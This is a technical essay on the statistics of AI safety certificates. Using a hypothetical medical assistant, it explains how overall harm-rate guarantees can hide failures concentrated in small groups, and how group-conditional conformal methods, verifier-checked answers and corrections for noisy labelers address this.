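The medical assistant's certificate limits harmful conversations to 0.1% of all traffic. Suppose 1% of the conversations come from people with kidney disease, who need lower doses of many drugs. If the assistant gives harmful advice in 10% of those conversations and in no others, its overall harm rate is 0.1% and the certificate is true. People on dialysis might account for only 0.1% of the traffic. The assistant could give harmful advice in every conversation with them, and the certificate would still be true as long as nobody else received any.

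In general, let a group make up a share $w$ of the traffic and fail at rate $r$, while everyone else fails at rate $r'$. The overall risk is $wr+(1-w)r'$. Since $r'$ can't be negative, an overall limit of $\varepsilon$ implies only that

$$r\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{w}.$$

This does not restrict any group with a share of $\varepsilon$ or less. The table applies the formula to the 0.1% certificate. Its last column shows what the operator can conclude, with 95% confidence, from the group's own clean conversations in a sample of 3,000.

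| Group's share of traffic | Failure rate the certificate allows in the group | Typical number in the sample | Limit from those clean cases alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% | 300 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 10% | 30 | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 3 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 100% | usually none | 100% |

For larger groups, the two limits agree because both come from the same few cases. A group with share $w$ supplies about $wn$ of the $n$ conversations, and $3/(wn)$ equals $3/n$ divided by $w$. The operator therefore learns almost nothing new by looking up the kidney patients in the sample.

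An assistant at these limits would rarely produce a sample with no harmful conversations, but less extreme cases often would. If the assistant harmed kidney patients in 2% of their conversations and nobody else, 3,000 random conversations would all be harmless 55% of the time, even though those patients face twenty times the certified rate of harm. If one conversation in 10,000 concerned a drug interaction that the assistant always got wrong, the sample would include none of those conversations 74% of the time.

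Conformal prediction usually allows a much higher error rate, such as 10%, which leaves more room for uneven performance. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, give the corresponding limit. If the target error rate is $\alpha$ and a group's share of the population is $\pi$, the group's coverage can fall short of the target by at most $\alpha(1-\pi)/\pi$. With a 90% coverage target, a group making up a fifth of the population could have only 50% coverage, and a group making up a tenth could have none.

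### Why failures cluster

A model often does worse on kinds of cases that were rare in its training data. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. The model detected 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of cervical fractures, which cross the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the total and, by these figures, about 7 of the 12 fractures the model missed.

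Other groups are harder to get right. The same model found 90.0% of the fractures that a radiologist described as subtle. More training examples might help with these groups, but some difficulty remains no matter how much data there is, for instance when patients' outcomes vary more.

Missing inputs are another cause. In the alarm study by Syed and Yasaei, alarms without a usable pulse signal made up 6% of cases and had 2.6 times the risk of alarms with every type of signal.

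A model can also learn a shortcut that works for most cases. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a tube called a chest drain, and 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in the test set already had one. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. It was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model did worst on untreated patients, for whom a collapsed lung can be fatal.

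Choosing a model by its average can make this worse. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) describes MIT research in which some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, even though their average performance there was still high. A certificate from the first hospital would not have applied at the second. But an operator who compares versions of the medical assistant on a single site's traffic takes a similar risk if she looks only at the average. The version with the lowest overall harm rate may be the worst one for kidney patients.

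### Groups that nobody has labeled

An operator who records each user's language can calculate a failure rate for each language, but she can't do this for a group that nobody has recorded. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues introduced the term hidden stratification for data containing unrecognized subsets of cases that affect a model's performance. The chest X-rays had labels for collapsed lungs but not for drains, so an ordinary test could not reveal the difference. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important groups don't always match the information most readily available to developers, such as a patient's age or sex.

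Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways to find such groups.

- **Listing the groups in advance.** An expert writes down the important types of case and labels the test data accordingly. This revealed the weakness on cervical fractures, but it can't reveal a type that the expert didn't think of, and new treatments or diseases can make the list out of date.
- **Looking through the errors.** A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed collapsed lungs had no drain. This takes less work than labeling every type, but it depends on the reviewer noticing a pattern, and a rare type may produce too few errors to form one.
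- **Clustering.** An algorithm sorts cases by the model's internal features, and a person then inspects clusters with unusually many errors. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same method barely separated the types that the researchers already knew about.

The last two methods work poorly on the medical assistant's clean sample, because it contains no errors to examine. The operator would have to find failures elsewhere, for example in users' complaints or in conversations where her staff try to provoke harmful advice. She could also review milder faults in the sample, such as doses that are correct but badly explained, hoping that they cluster in the same parts of the traffic as the dangerous ones.

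### Two medical audits of known groups

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) used answers from 442,067 people in a US health survey. The models predicted whether a person had ever had a heart attack, which about 5.7% reported. The researchers applied split conformal prediction with a 90% target, which gave each person a set of predicted answers containing "yes", "no", both or neither.

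Overall coverage met the target, but it was about 99% for people aged 18 to 39 and 82% for those aged 60 and over. It was 94% for women and 86% for men. The pattern was the same for three very different kinds of model. Each test used about 88,000 people, so sampling noise can't explain gaps this large.

The method chooses one threshold for everybody so that overall coverage is 90%. Heart attacks are rare among young adults, so "no" is nearly always right for them. Their coverage is above 90%, which allows more misses among older people while the average still meets the target. For people aged 60 and over, the method gave both "yes" and "no" 59% of the time, which doesn't help a clinician. When it gave a single answer, it was wrong 44% of the time.

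The study also shows that the choice of loss can change which group appears to do worse. Women had better coverage than men, but one of the models, used with a fixed screening threshold, detected only 75% of women's past heart attacks, compared with 89% of men's. Most women have never had a heart attack, so a model can have good coverage for women mainly by being right about those who haven't.

Zhong and colleagues audited Alzheimer's disease forecasts for two groups of patients and volunteers, with 400 and 658 people. Two models predicted measurements such as brain-scan results and memory scores one, two and four years ahead, and conformal prediction put a band around each forecast. The researchers considered nine attributes, including age, sex, genetic risk and severity of symptoms. For every attribute except sex, which has no obvious direction of risk, they named the highest-risk group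 before looking at its coverage.

Overall coverage stayed at the target. In the groups defined by clinical risk, coverage fell short by an average of 6.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9). Across the demographic groups, the average shortfall was zero, although coverage was about 5 points short for people aged 80 and over and up to 9 points short for people with little education.

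Zhong and colleagues report a shortfall in 57 of 68 combinations of group, model and target. This count appears to include a second method that calibrates each small group separately. The bands calibrated on the whole population fell short by more than a percentage point in 44% of combinations. Some of the groups are also very small. For people with the most severe symptoms, coverage was 82.5% against a 90% target, but this figure is based on only 40 follow-up visits.

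The size of the forecast errors explains much of the pattern. Some high-risk groups have more very large errors than the whole population, so a band wide enough to cover 90% of all patients covers less than 90% of patients in those groups. Across 90 larger groups, coverage tended to be lower in groups that needed a wider band relative to the common width (correlation −0.83). Adding patients would give a more precise estimate of the common width, but that width would still be too narrow for these high-risk groups.

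The guarantee held in both studies. It promised 90% coverage, or 95% in some of the Alzheimer's tests, averaged over everyone. A hospital would have been wrong to assume the same coverage for its oldest or sickest patients.

### Uneven guarantees by language and subject

Language models show similar differences. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested two models on multiple-choice medical questions. Overall coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings. But at the 90% target, one of the models, Qwen, had coverage ranging from 81% to 96% across English subjects and from 78% to 96% across Arabic ones.

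The study treats these figures as exploratory, and anyone who compares many subjects will find some low scores by chance. Chance could plausibly explain the lowest English result, 81% on 74 microbiology questions, but it is much less likely to explain the lowest Arabic result, 78% on 128 surgery questions.

*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Vangala, 2026) gives a clearer example by language, although it used a simple classifier based on word and character counts. The classifier sorted news articles in 16 African languages into seven topics. The system assigned a topic automatically if the conformal set contained exactly one, and otherwise sent the article to a person. With one threshold for all languages, coverage was 90.2% overall, but 77.5% for Somali and 96.4% for Nigerian Pidgin. The system labeled about 90% of Somali articles automatically, and 79.5% of those labels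 were right. So about 19% of all Somali articles got a wrong label without human review, nearly twice the 10% that the method allows on average.

*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model. Given requests to a voice assistant in 51 languages, the model had to choose what the user wanted from 59 options. With a single threshold and a 90% target, average coverage was 91%, but coverage was below the target in 16 languages and lowest in Khmer, at 84%.

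This is weaker evidence than it seems. With only 150 requests per language, chance alone would put measured coverage below 90% in about 15 of the 51 languages, even if true coverage were 91% in every one. The requests were also translations of one another, so they were not independent and the method had no formal guarantee here.

Yao and colleagues' main experiment was larger, with 1,000 requests per language, and it showed a different inequality: the share of requests handled automatically varied by language. The system acted on a request only if the model gave its top answer a probability of at least 90%, and passed the rest to a person. GPT-6 Luna handled 59% of English requests automatically, 36% of Swahili ones and 27% of Javanese ones. Its error rate on those requests was at most about 8% in every language.

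An operator who certified only that error rate would miss most of the difference between languages. For 32% of Swahili requests, the model had the right answer but passed the request to a person anyway, compared with 22% for English. The loss doesn't include the time those users spend waiting. Translating requests into English first raised the share handled automatically to 58% for Swahili and 57% for Javanese.

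### When the average is the right quantity

An average is a good summary when each failure does little harm and the failures are spread evenly across users. Suppose the medical assistant formats 2% of its replies badly, and all the bad ones are about diet. If everyone asks about diet now and then, each user gets close to the average number of badly formatted replies over a year, even though the failures are all on one topic.

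Failures affect users very differently if they cluster by person. Suppose a service has a failure rate of 0.1% and each user uses it 1,000 times a year. If failures are spread evenly, each user can expect about one a year. If they all fall on 1% of the users, each of those users has about 100 a year and the others have none. The operator's certificate is the same in both cases. Users who keep getting slow replies could switch to another service, but the good advice other people received doesn't compensate someone who was advised to take a harmful dose.

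The average failure rate is also the right quantity for anyone who has to deal with the total number of failures. An insurer that pays for every harmful reply, or a clinic deciding how many staff should handle complaints, needs that rate multiplied by the volume of replies. A health service choosing between two assistants may reasonably start with the one that harms fewer people overall.

A group with a high failure rate may still be better off with the system than without it. If kidney patients get harmful advice in 5% of their conversations with the assistant but got it in 8% of their calls to the telephone line it replaced, switching the assistant off would hurt them. Making this comparison requires the group's failure rate under both systems, which an overall certificate doesn't provide.

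Even people who care only about the overall failure rate have a reason to find out where the failures are, because that rate can change with the mix of users unless the failure rate is the same in every group. Suppose kidney patients are 1% of the traffic and get harmful advice in 9% of their conversations, while nobody else gets any. The overall rate is then 0.09%, within the certificate's limit. If a kidney charity recommends the assistant and those patients become 5% of the traffic, the overall rate rises to 0.45%, even though the rate within each group hasn't changed.

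In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested a change of this kind on language models that decline to answer when unsure. They chose a single threshold to keep the error rate within a limit. When they changed the mix of question groups, the models exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Unlike the shortfalls in the two medical audits, these failures happened after the guarantee had stopped applying.

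## Guarantees for groups and for single inputs

A certificate for all traffic doesn't show how often the medical assistant gives harmful advice to patients with kidney disease, or in reply to one patient's exact question. The operator can narrow the guarantee to groups named in advance if she collects enough conversations from each. She can't narrow it to every single question without assumptions about how the assistant behaves outside her sample.

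### Every single input

Two assistants could behave identically except on one question, which makes up one in a million conversations. The first always answers it safely and the second always answers it harmfully. A random sample of 3,000 conversations has a 0.3% chance of including the question. If the sample doesn't include it, the two assistants produce the same data.

The second assistant's harm rate on this question is 100%, so a valid procedure must give a limit of 100% in at least 95% of samples. It must then give 100% for the first assistant in at least 94.7% of samples. The first assistant is safe, but its bound is vacuous because the sample almost never contains evidence of its safety.

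Vovk proved a general result of this kind for conformal prediction, using ideas from Lei and Wasserman's *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012). Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage for every possible patient, whatever the distribution, but in some region of patients it leaves a certain diagnosis out of its prediction sets more than 10% of the time. We can shrink the region until a sample almost certainly contains nobody from it, then change the distribution so that everyone in the region has that diagnosis. The data look almost the same as before, so the method still leaves the diagnosis out too often. Each omission is now an error, so coverage in the region falls below the guaranteed 90%.

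The method must therefore include each possible diagnosis at least 90% of the time for almost every patient. With 59 possible diagnoses, its sets would contain at least 53 on average. For numerical predictions, Lei and Wasserman prove that the intervals must be infinitely long.

These results have two exceptions. The first is an input that appears repeatedly in the sample or that the operator can test directly, as when she asks about ibuprofen 3,000 times. The second is when she can assume that outcomes change smoothly between similar inputs, because similar cases then provide information about an unseen one. Under such conditions, Lei and Wasserman's method approaches the target coverage at each input as the sample grows.

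*A note on conditional PAC-efficient reasoning in large language model routing* (Zeng and Jing, 2025) considers routers that send each question to either a fast model or a slower expert. If a router has to limit failures to 5% at every input, it can use the fast model at most 5% of the time on inputs where that model's loss is too high. It could still use the fast model freely on all other inputs if it could recognize them. But the router learns about losses only from calibration questions, so it can't rule out a high loss on a new question. A guarantee that holds for any pair of models therefore forces it to send nearly every question to the expert.

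### Every group above a certain size

Barber and colleagues examine a weaker target, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A simple way to reach it is to use a method that misses only 0.5% of all cases, because it then misses at most 5% of any such group, even if all its misses fall there. This makes the predictions less precise. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, a 99.5% interval is 43% wider than a 95% one. Protecting every group with a 1% share takes a 99.95% interval, which is 78% wider than the 95% one.

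Barber and colleagues prove that essentially no method does better when inputs vary continuously. "Every group" includes groups nobody would think to name. One is all the patients whose predictions are wrong, plus enough others to make up 10% of patients. Its miss rate is ten times the overall rate, so the overall rate can be at most 0.5% if this group's rate is to stay within 5%. Membership in this group depends on outcomes as well as patients' characteristics, but the proof shows that a method that protects every group defined by characteristics alone must also protect groups like this one.

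By the same reasoning, the medical assistant's operator needs an overall limit of 0.001% to ensure that no group with a 1% share has a harm rate above 0.1%. Establishing that limit takes about 300,000 clean conversations.

Intervals can be shorter when the guarantee covers only a restricted family of groups. Barber and colleagues measure a family's richness by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its groups can divide in every possible way. If the VC dimension is small enough relative to the sample size, a modified conformal method gives intervals nearly as short as the best intervals of the same form. If it is more than about twice the sample size, the simple method is again essentially the best available, at least for a slightly stronger form of the guarantee. For groups defined by a cutoff on a weighted sum of $d$ features, the VC dimension is $d+1$. Language models often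 represent a text by several thousand numbers, so 1,000 labeled cases would be too few to protect every group of this kind.

### Ten groups named in advance

Lei and Wasserman point out that a named group has a positive probability, so the sample contains repeated observations from it. Vovk's group version of conformal prediction compares each new case only with calibration cases in the same category. He tested it on a spam filter with a target error rate of 5%. With one threshold for all messages, the error rate was 3.6% for legitimate email and 9.1% for spam. With a separate threshold for each type, both rates were about 5.1%. He advises against categories with fewer than about 100 cases.

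Certificates work in a similar way. Suppose the operator names ten groups of patients and wants to state, with 95% confidence, that the harm rate is at most 0.1% in every one of them. If she splits her $\delta$ of 5% equally, each group gets 0.5% and needs

$$n\approx\frac{\ln(1/0.005)}{0.001}\approx5{,}300$$

clean conversations. The table compares this with other plans.

| Statement | Clean conversations per group | Total |
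|---|---|---|
| At most 0.1% overall | no minimum | 3,000 |
| At most 0.1% in each group, with 95% confidence for each separately | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| At most 0.1% in all ten groups, with 95% confidence for the whole list | 5,300 | 53,000 |
| At most 1.75% in all ten groups, with 95% confidence for the whole list | 300 | 3,000 |

Most of the increase in sample size comes from sampling ten groups instead of one. Splitting $\delta$ among the groups adds 77%, which the operator can avoid by releasing the assistant only when all ten groups pass.

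These totals assume that she can choose conversations by group. If the smallest group is 1% of the traffic and she draws at random, she has to go through about 530,000 conversations to find 5,300 from that group. She only needs to check 53,000 of them for harm if she can easily identify each patient's group.

Passing ten tests is also much harder than passing one. An assistant with a true harm rate of 0.01% in every group, a tenth of the limit, would produce ten samples with no failures only 0.5% of the time. To pass all ten tests 90% of the time, its rate would have to be about two in a million. The operator can instead decide before testing to allow one failure in each group. She then needs about 7,400 conversations per group, but a rate of about 20 in a million is low enough for the same 90% chance of passing.

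### Large families of overlapping groups

Patients differ in age, language, illness and medication, and the combinations can run into the millions. These groups overlap, so one conversation can count towards many of them. The sample size needed per group grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. With a million groups, each needs about 16,800 clean conversations, roughly three times as many as with ten groups. But every group still has to be large enough to supply them.

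Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, study how to train one model that does well in every group of a large family $\mathcal G$. Its loss should satisfy

$$L_g(h)\ \le\ \min_{h'\in\mathcal H}L_g(h')+\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every group }g\in\mathcal G,$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$ and $\mathcal H$ is a set of comparison models. As *Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning Using ERM* (2023) explains, the model has to compete in each group with one trained specifically for that group. Rothblum and Yona characterize the losses for which such a model is guaranteed to exist. For those losses, they construct a learning algorithm whose data requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of groups.

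This guarantee is relative to the best comparison model. If that model gives kidney patients harmful advice in 8% of their conversations, the trained model may do so slightly more often. An operator who wants an absolute limit still has to test the trained model on conversations with kidney patients.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced a related property of predicted probabilities in *Multicalibration* (2018). Suppose the assistant's filter estimates the probability that a draft reply is dangerous. The filter is multicalibrated if its estimates are approximately calibrated within every group in the family, so a rating of 3% means roughly the same risk for kidney patients as for anyone else.

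The training algorithm looks for a group and a rating at which the estimates are wrong on average, shifts those estimates by the average error, and repeats. If the affected drafts make up a share $w$ of the total and their average error is $g$, the shift lowers the filter's mean squared error by $wg^2$. The mean squared error starts at no more than 1, so the process has to stop. If the algorithm corrects only errors of at least 5 percentage points that affect at least 1% of drafts, it makes at most 40,000 corrections.

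Lee and Ren use a weaker version of this idea, multiaccuracy, to put the different guarantees into one formula. Let $\alpha(x)$ be the miss rate at input $x$ and $\alpha$ the limit. The limit holds at almost every input exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\,(\alpha(X)-\alpha)\right]\le0$$

for every non-negative function $f$. If the requirement covers only the function that equals 1 everywhere, it is the ordinary average guarantee. A function that equals 1 inside a group and 0 outside gives the guarantee for that group. The operator chooses how narrow the guarantee is by choosing the functions.

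*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) describes how a model can treat every group on a list acceptably and still treat a combination of them badly. Suppose the operator certifies a harm rate of at most 0.1% for men, women, people under 60 and people over 60, and the four combinations of age and sex are equally common. If the assistant gave harmful advice in 0.2% of conversations with older women and younger men, and in none with the others, all four certificates would be true, but older women would face twice the certified rate.

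Kearns and colleagues propose checking every subgroup in a structured family, such as all combinations of recorded attributes. Finding the worst-treated subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case, so they rely on heuristics. A larger family doesn't protect patients whose illness nobody recorded, and Barber and colleagues' result rules out a useful guarantee for all possible groups.

### Two tests on language models

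*Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends the method of *PAC Reasoning* to groups. The system answers a question with a quick model if an uncertainty score is below a threshold, and otherwise with a model that reasons at length. Each group has its own threshold. As in the original method, the guarantee limits only the extra errors that the quick model causes.

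The table shows results for a score based on the quick model's own probabilities. With separate thresholds, the excess error in groups fell to zero on all three benchmarks.

| Benchmark and error limit | Excess error in groups with one threshold | Tokens saved with one threshold | Tokens saved with a threshold per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics), 5% | 1.0 points | 57% | 43% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), 8% | 10.3 points | 28% | 11% |
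| GPQA (science), 15% | 0.3 points | 9% | 14% |

Savings fell on the first two benchmarks. Huang and colleagues attribute this to having fewer calibration questions per group. Some loss could remain even with unlimited data, because a group that exceeded its limit must send more questions to the slower model. On GPQA, separate thresholds raised the savings for two of the three uncertainty scores tested. A group in which the quick model is reliable can use it more often once it no longer shares a threshold with harder groups.

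The 95% confidence level applies to each group separately, so the chance that at least one group exceeds its limit can be higher than 5%. The thresholds also rely on a bell-curve approximation, which is least reliable for small groups, and MATH-500 has only 500 problems to divide among its subjects. When no group labels were available, the researchers sorted questions into three clusters by uncertainty score. The guarantee then covers those clusters, which may not match any subject or kind of user.

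Salem and colleagues use models that decline to answer when unsure. They arrange groups in a hierarchy, divide $\delta$ among all of them, and set a confidence threshold for each. A model answers a question if its confidence meets the threshold for the most specific certified group or, failing that, for a broader one. The main test set an error limit of 10% and used 1,172 multiple-choice science questions, half of them for calibration.

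| Model | Answered with one threshold | Error | Answered with the hierarchy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 7.0% | 47.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 6.7% | 47.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 5.4% | 8.4% | 2.5% |

Qwen's error exceeded the limit in 11% of 500 random splits of the questions with one threshold, and in none with the hierarchy. But with the hierarchy, Qwen gave about 320 fewer right answers per 1,000 questions, along with about 50 fewer wrong ones. Dividing $\delta$ accounts for about 11 points of the 37-point drop in the share of questions answered. The rest comes from calibrating each broader group only on the questions that its more specific groups left unanswered, which tend to be harder.

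The final error of 1.8% is far below the 10% the operator would have accepted, so much of this caution was unnecessary for the stated goal. The groups were also artificial. The questions had no subject labels, so the researchers sorted them into easy, medium and hard using the model's own confidence, the same score used to decide whether it answers. The test therefore measures the downside of a finer guarantee better than its benefit to any real group of users. On a harder benchmark, most of the models declined every question, and Llama still exceeded the limit by 1.4 points in one group.

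### Answers that come with a proof

Another approach checks the model's answer to a particular input instead of predicting whether it will be right. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train "self-proving models", which must convince a separate algorithm, the verifier, that their answers are correct. The verifier sends questions, the model replies, and after one or more rounds the verifier accepts or rejects the answer.

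One of their models computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 48 and 18, it should answer 6. A standard proof consists of two more numbers, $-1$ and 3, for which

$$(-1)\times48+3\times18=6.$$

The verifier checks this sum and checks that 6 divides both 48 and 18. Any number that divides both must also divide the sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The verifier doesn't need to know how the model found the answer.

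The guarantee has an average part and a part that holds for every input.

- **On average:** for an input drawn at random from a stated distribution, the model gives a correct answer and convinces the verifier with high probability.
- **For every input:** if the answer is wrong, no model can convince the verifier, except with some small probability $s$. This property is called soundness.

The probability $s$ comes from the verifier's random choices, not from the choice of input. If one run of the check accepts a wrong answer with probability at most one half, 20 independent runs reduce this bound to about one in a million. The check for the common divisor uses no randomness, so $s$ is zero.

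Soundness is a property of the verifier, so it holds even for a badly trained or adversarial model. It also holds when the inputs change. If users start asking harder questions, the verifier may reject more answers, but it is no more likely to accept a wrong one. The part of the guarantee that holds only on average has the same weakness as any marginal guarantee, because the rejections may all fall on one group of users, who would then get no answer rather than a wrong one.

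Training affects only how often the model succeeds. Lecture slides from MIT list two training methods. In transcript learning, the model learns from examples of exchanges that the verifier accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, it generates its own exchanges and learns from those the verifier accepts.

In theory, many problems have a suitable verifier. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes the simplest case, the class NP, in which a fast algorithm can check an answer using a short written certificate, without further exchange. Letting the verifier question the prover extends this much further. According to *State of the Art Report* (2023), Shamir proved in 1992 that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But the prover in this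 theorem can have unlimited computing power, so the theorem doesn't imply that a language model could learn to produce the proofs.

The larger obstacle is that someone has to define a correct answer precisely enough for an algorithm to check. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that self-proving models depend on hand-designed verifiers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly, so a human reviewer is not an adequate substitute.

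Nobody has such a definition of safe medical advice. The operator could write a verifier for something narrower, such as whether every dose in a reply is within a published table's maximum for the patient's age and kidney function. If the assistant sends only replies that pass, all of them will keep doses within those limits, even when the question is new. But the verifier would also accept a permitted dose of the wrong drug.

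## Guarantees that inherit the errors of the labels

Unlike a greatest common divisor, which a program can check, harm in medical advice has to be judged by a labeler. The medical assistant's certificate therefore limits the rate of conversations that its labeler calls harmful. If the labeler misses some harm, the true rate can exceed 0.1% even if the operator sampled properly and the traffic never changed. Lamb and colleagues' certificates for safety judges have the same gap, since they assume that every case in the data has its one correct label.

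### A labeler with known errors

Two numbers describe a labeler's accuracy. The sensitivity $s$ is the share of harmful conversations that the labeler flags, and the specificity $c$ is the share of harmless conversations that it clears. If a share $r$ of all conversations is harmful, the flagged rate is

$$q=s\,r+(1-c)(1-r).$$

The first term is the harm the labeler catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for $r$ gives

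$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{flagged rate}-(1-c)}{s+c-1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as labelers.

Suppose the medical assistant's labeler flags 80% of harmful conversations. The 0.1% limit on the flagged rate then implies a limit of $0.1\%/0.8=0.125\%$ on the true rate of harmful conversations. This limit holds even if the labeler also flags some harmless conversations, because false alarms only increase the flagged rate.

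False alarms matter more when the operator wants an estimate instead of an upper limit. Suppose another labeler flags 2% of all conversations, falsely flags 1.5% of the harmless ones and catches 80% of the harmful ones. The true rate is

$$\frac{0.02-0.015}{0.8+0.985-1}\approx0.64\%.$$

In 10,000 conversations, this labeler flags 200, of which about 51 are harmful. It also clears about 13 that are harmful.

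The correction works only if the labeler flags harmful cases more often than harmless ones, an assumption that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states. If $s+c=1$, the labeler flags both equally often and its flags carry no information. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when $s+c-1$ is small. For example, with a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 90%, an error of half a percentage point in the flagged rate changes the estimated true rate by five points.

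An operator who knows only the overall share of wrong labels can still bound the true failure rate, because it can't differ from the flagged rate by more than that share. If 0.5% of labels are wrong, a flagged rate of at most 0.1% means a true rate of at most 0.6%. Even very accurate labels can have a higher error rate than the failure rate the certificate allows, as in this example.

### Measuring the labeler

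The operator can estimate $s$ and $c$ by asking experts to label conversations that the labeler has also judged. Suppose the labeler catches 40 of 50 conversations that the experts consider harmful. The estimated sensitivity is 80%, but the true value could easily be lower. If she splits her 5% $\delta$ equally between this test and the traffic sample, the lower limit on sensitivity is 66% and the upper limit on the flagged rate is 0.123%. The limit on the true rate is then 0.19% instead of 0.125%.

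Uncertainty about false alarms can be far more damaging. Suppose the 1.5% in the second example came from 15 false flags among 1,000 harmless conversations. A 95% interval for the false-flag rate runs from 0.84% to 2.46%, so the true harm rate could be anywhere from zero to about 1.5%, even if the other two numbers are exact.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an approximate variance that includes all three sources of uncertainty:

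$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)\approx\frac{1}{(s+c-1)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+(1-r)^2\,\frac{c(1-c)}{m_0}+r^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right].$$

Here $n$ is the number of conversations that only the labeler judged, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of harmless and harmful ones that the experts also judged. When harm is rare, $r^2$ is tiny and the specificity term matters most. To estimate the harm rate in the example to within 0.1 percentage points, the operator would need expert labels for about 92,000 harmless conversations. Having experts recheck every conversation the labeler flags takes much less expert work, and it removes the false alarms, leaving only the misses to correct for.

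Lee and colleagues tested their intervals in simulations with 1,000 judged cases and 200 expert labels. Intervals based on the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true value, except at a few values where the two kinds of error canceled. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to GPT-5.4, which judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. In 164 pairs with known answers, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers recalculated the corrected rate 10,000 times, each time resampling the papers and redrawing the sensitivity and specificity. The resulting interval reflects the small size of the test but assumes that the model was equally accurate across all 65,704 pairs it judged.

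### Random errors and blind spots

Some labeling errors are random, such as when a reviewer presses the wrong button. Suppose each label has a 20% chance of being flipped, regardless of the case. A model that truly fails at rate $r$ then has a measured failure rate of $0.2+0.6r$. The better of two models still looks better on average, but the measured difference is only 60% of the true one, so detecting it takes about $1/0.6^2\approx2.8$ times as many cases. Angluin and Laird proved in 1988 that learning from examples remains possible under this kind of noise as long as the flip rate is below one half.

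The factor of 2.8 doesn't apply to a certificate for rare failures. With a 20% flip rate, the labels for 3,000 harmless conversations would include about 600 false alarms. Even if the operator knew the flip rate exactly, she would need about 1.2 million conversations to show that a harmless assistant's true failure rate is at most 0.1%. More data can therefore overcome random errors, but the amount needed can be very large.

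More reviewers can help too. If each is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of five is wrong 5.8% of the time and a majority of fifteen 0.4%. Some of the error in language-model judges is also random, and asking them repeatedly can reduce it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) used a judge's own probabilities to calculate its chance of preferring one answer over another. For 43% of the pairs, that chance was between 20% and 80%, so asking again could easily reverse the verdict.

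Repeated review doesn't correct an error that every reviewer makes. Suppose none of the operator's reviewers knows that a certain antibiotic is dangerous with a common blood thinner. The assistant recommends the combination in 0.5% of conversations, and the reviewers clear them all. After three million conversations with no harm flagged, the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of one in a million, while the true harm rate is 0.5%. The reviewers' sensitivity to this kind of harm is zero, so no sample size can bound its rate.

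A single figure for sensitivity can hide a weakness of this sort. Suppose a judge catches 95% of overdoses and 20% of dangerous drug combinations. Its sensitivity is 80% on a test set where 80% of the harmful conversations are overdoses, but 35% in real traffic if only 20% of the harmful conversations there are overdoses. If the judge then flags 0.1% of real conversations with no false alarms, the true rate of harmful conversations is about 0.29%, while an estimate based on the test-set sensitivity would be 0.125%.

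*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored agents handling transactions over several turns of conversation. The judge recognized only about a fifth of the known failure patterns, and it reported no failures in one batch. The standard correction, which divides the reported rate by the judge's sensitivity, still gives zero for that batch. The paper concludes that bounding the true failure rate from such a report requires independent human labels.

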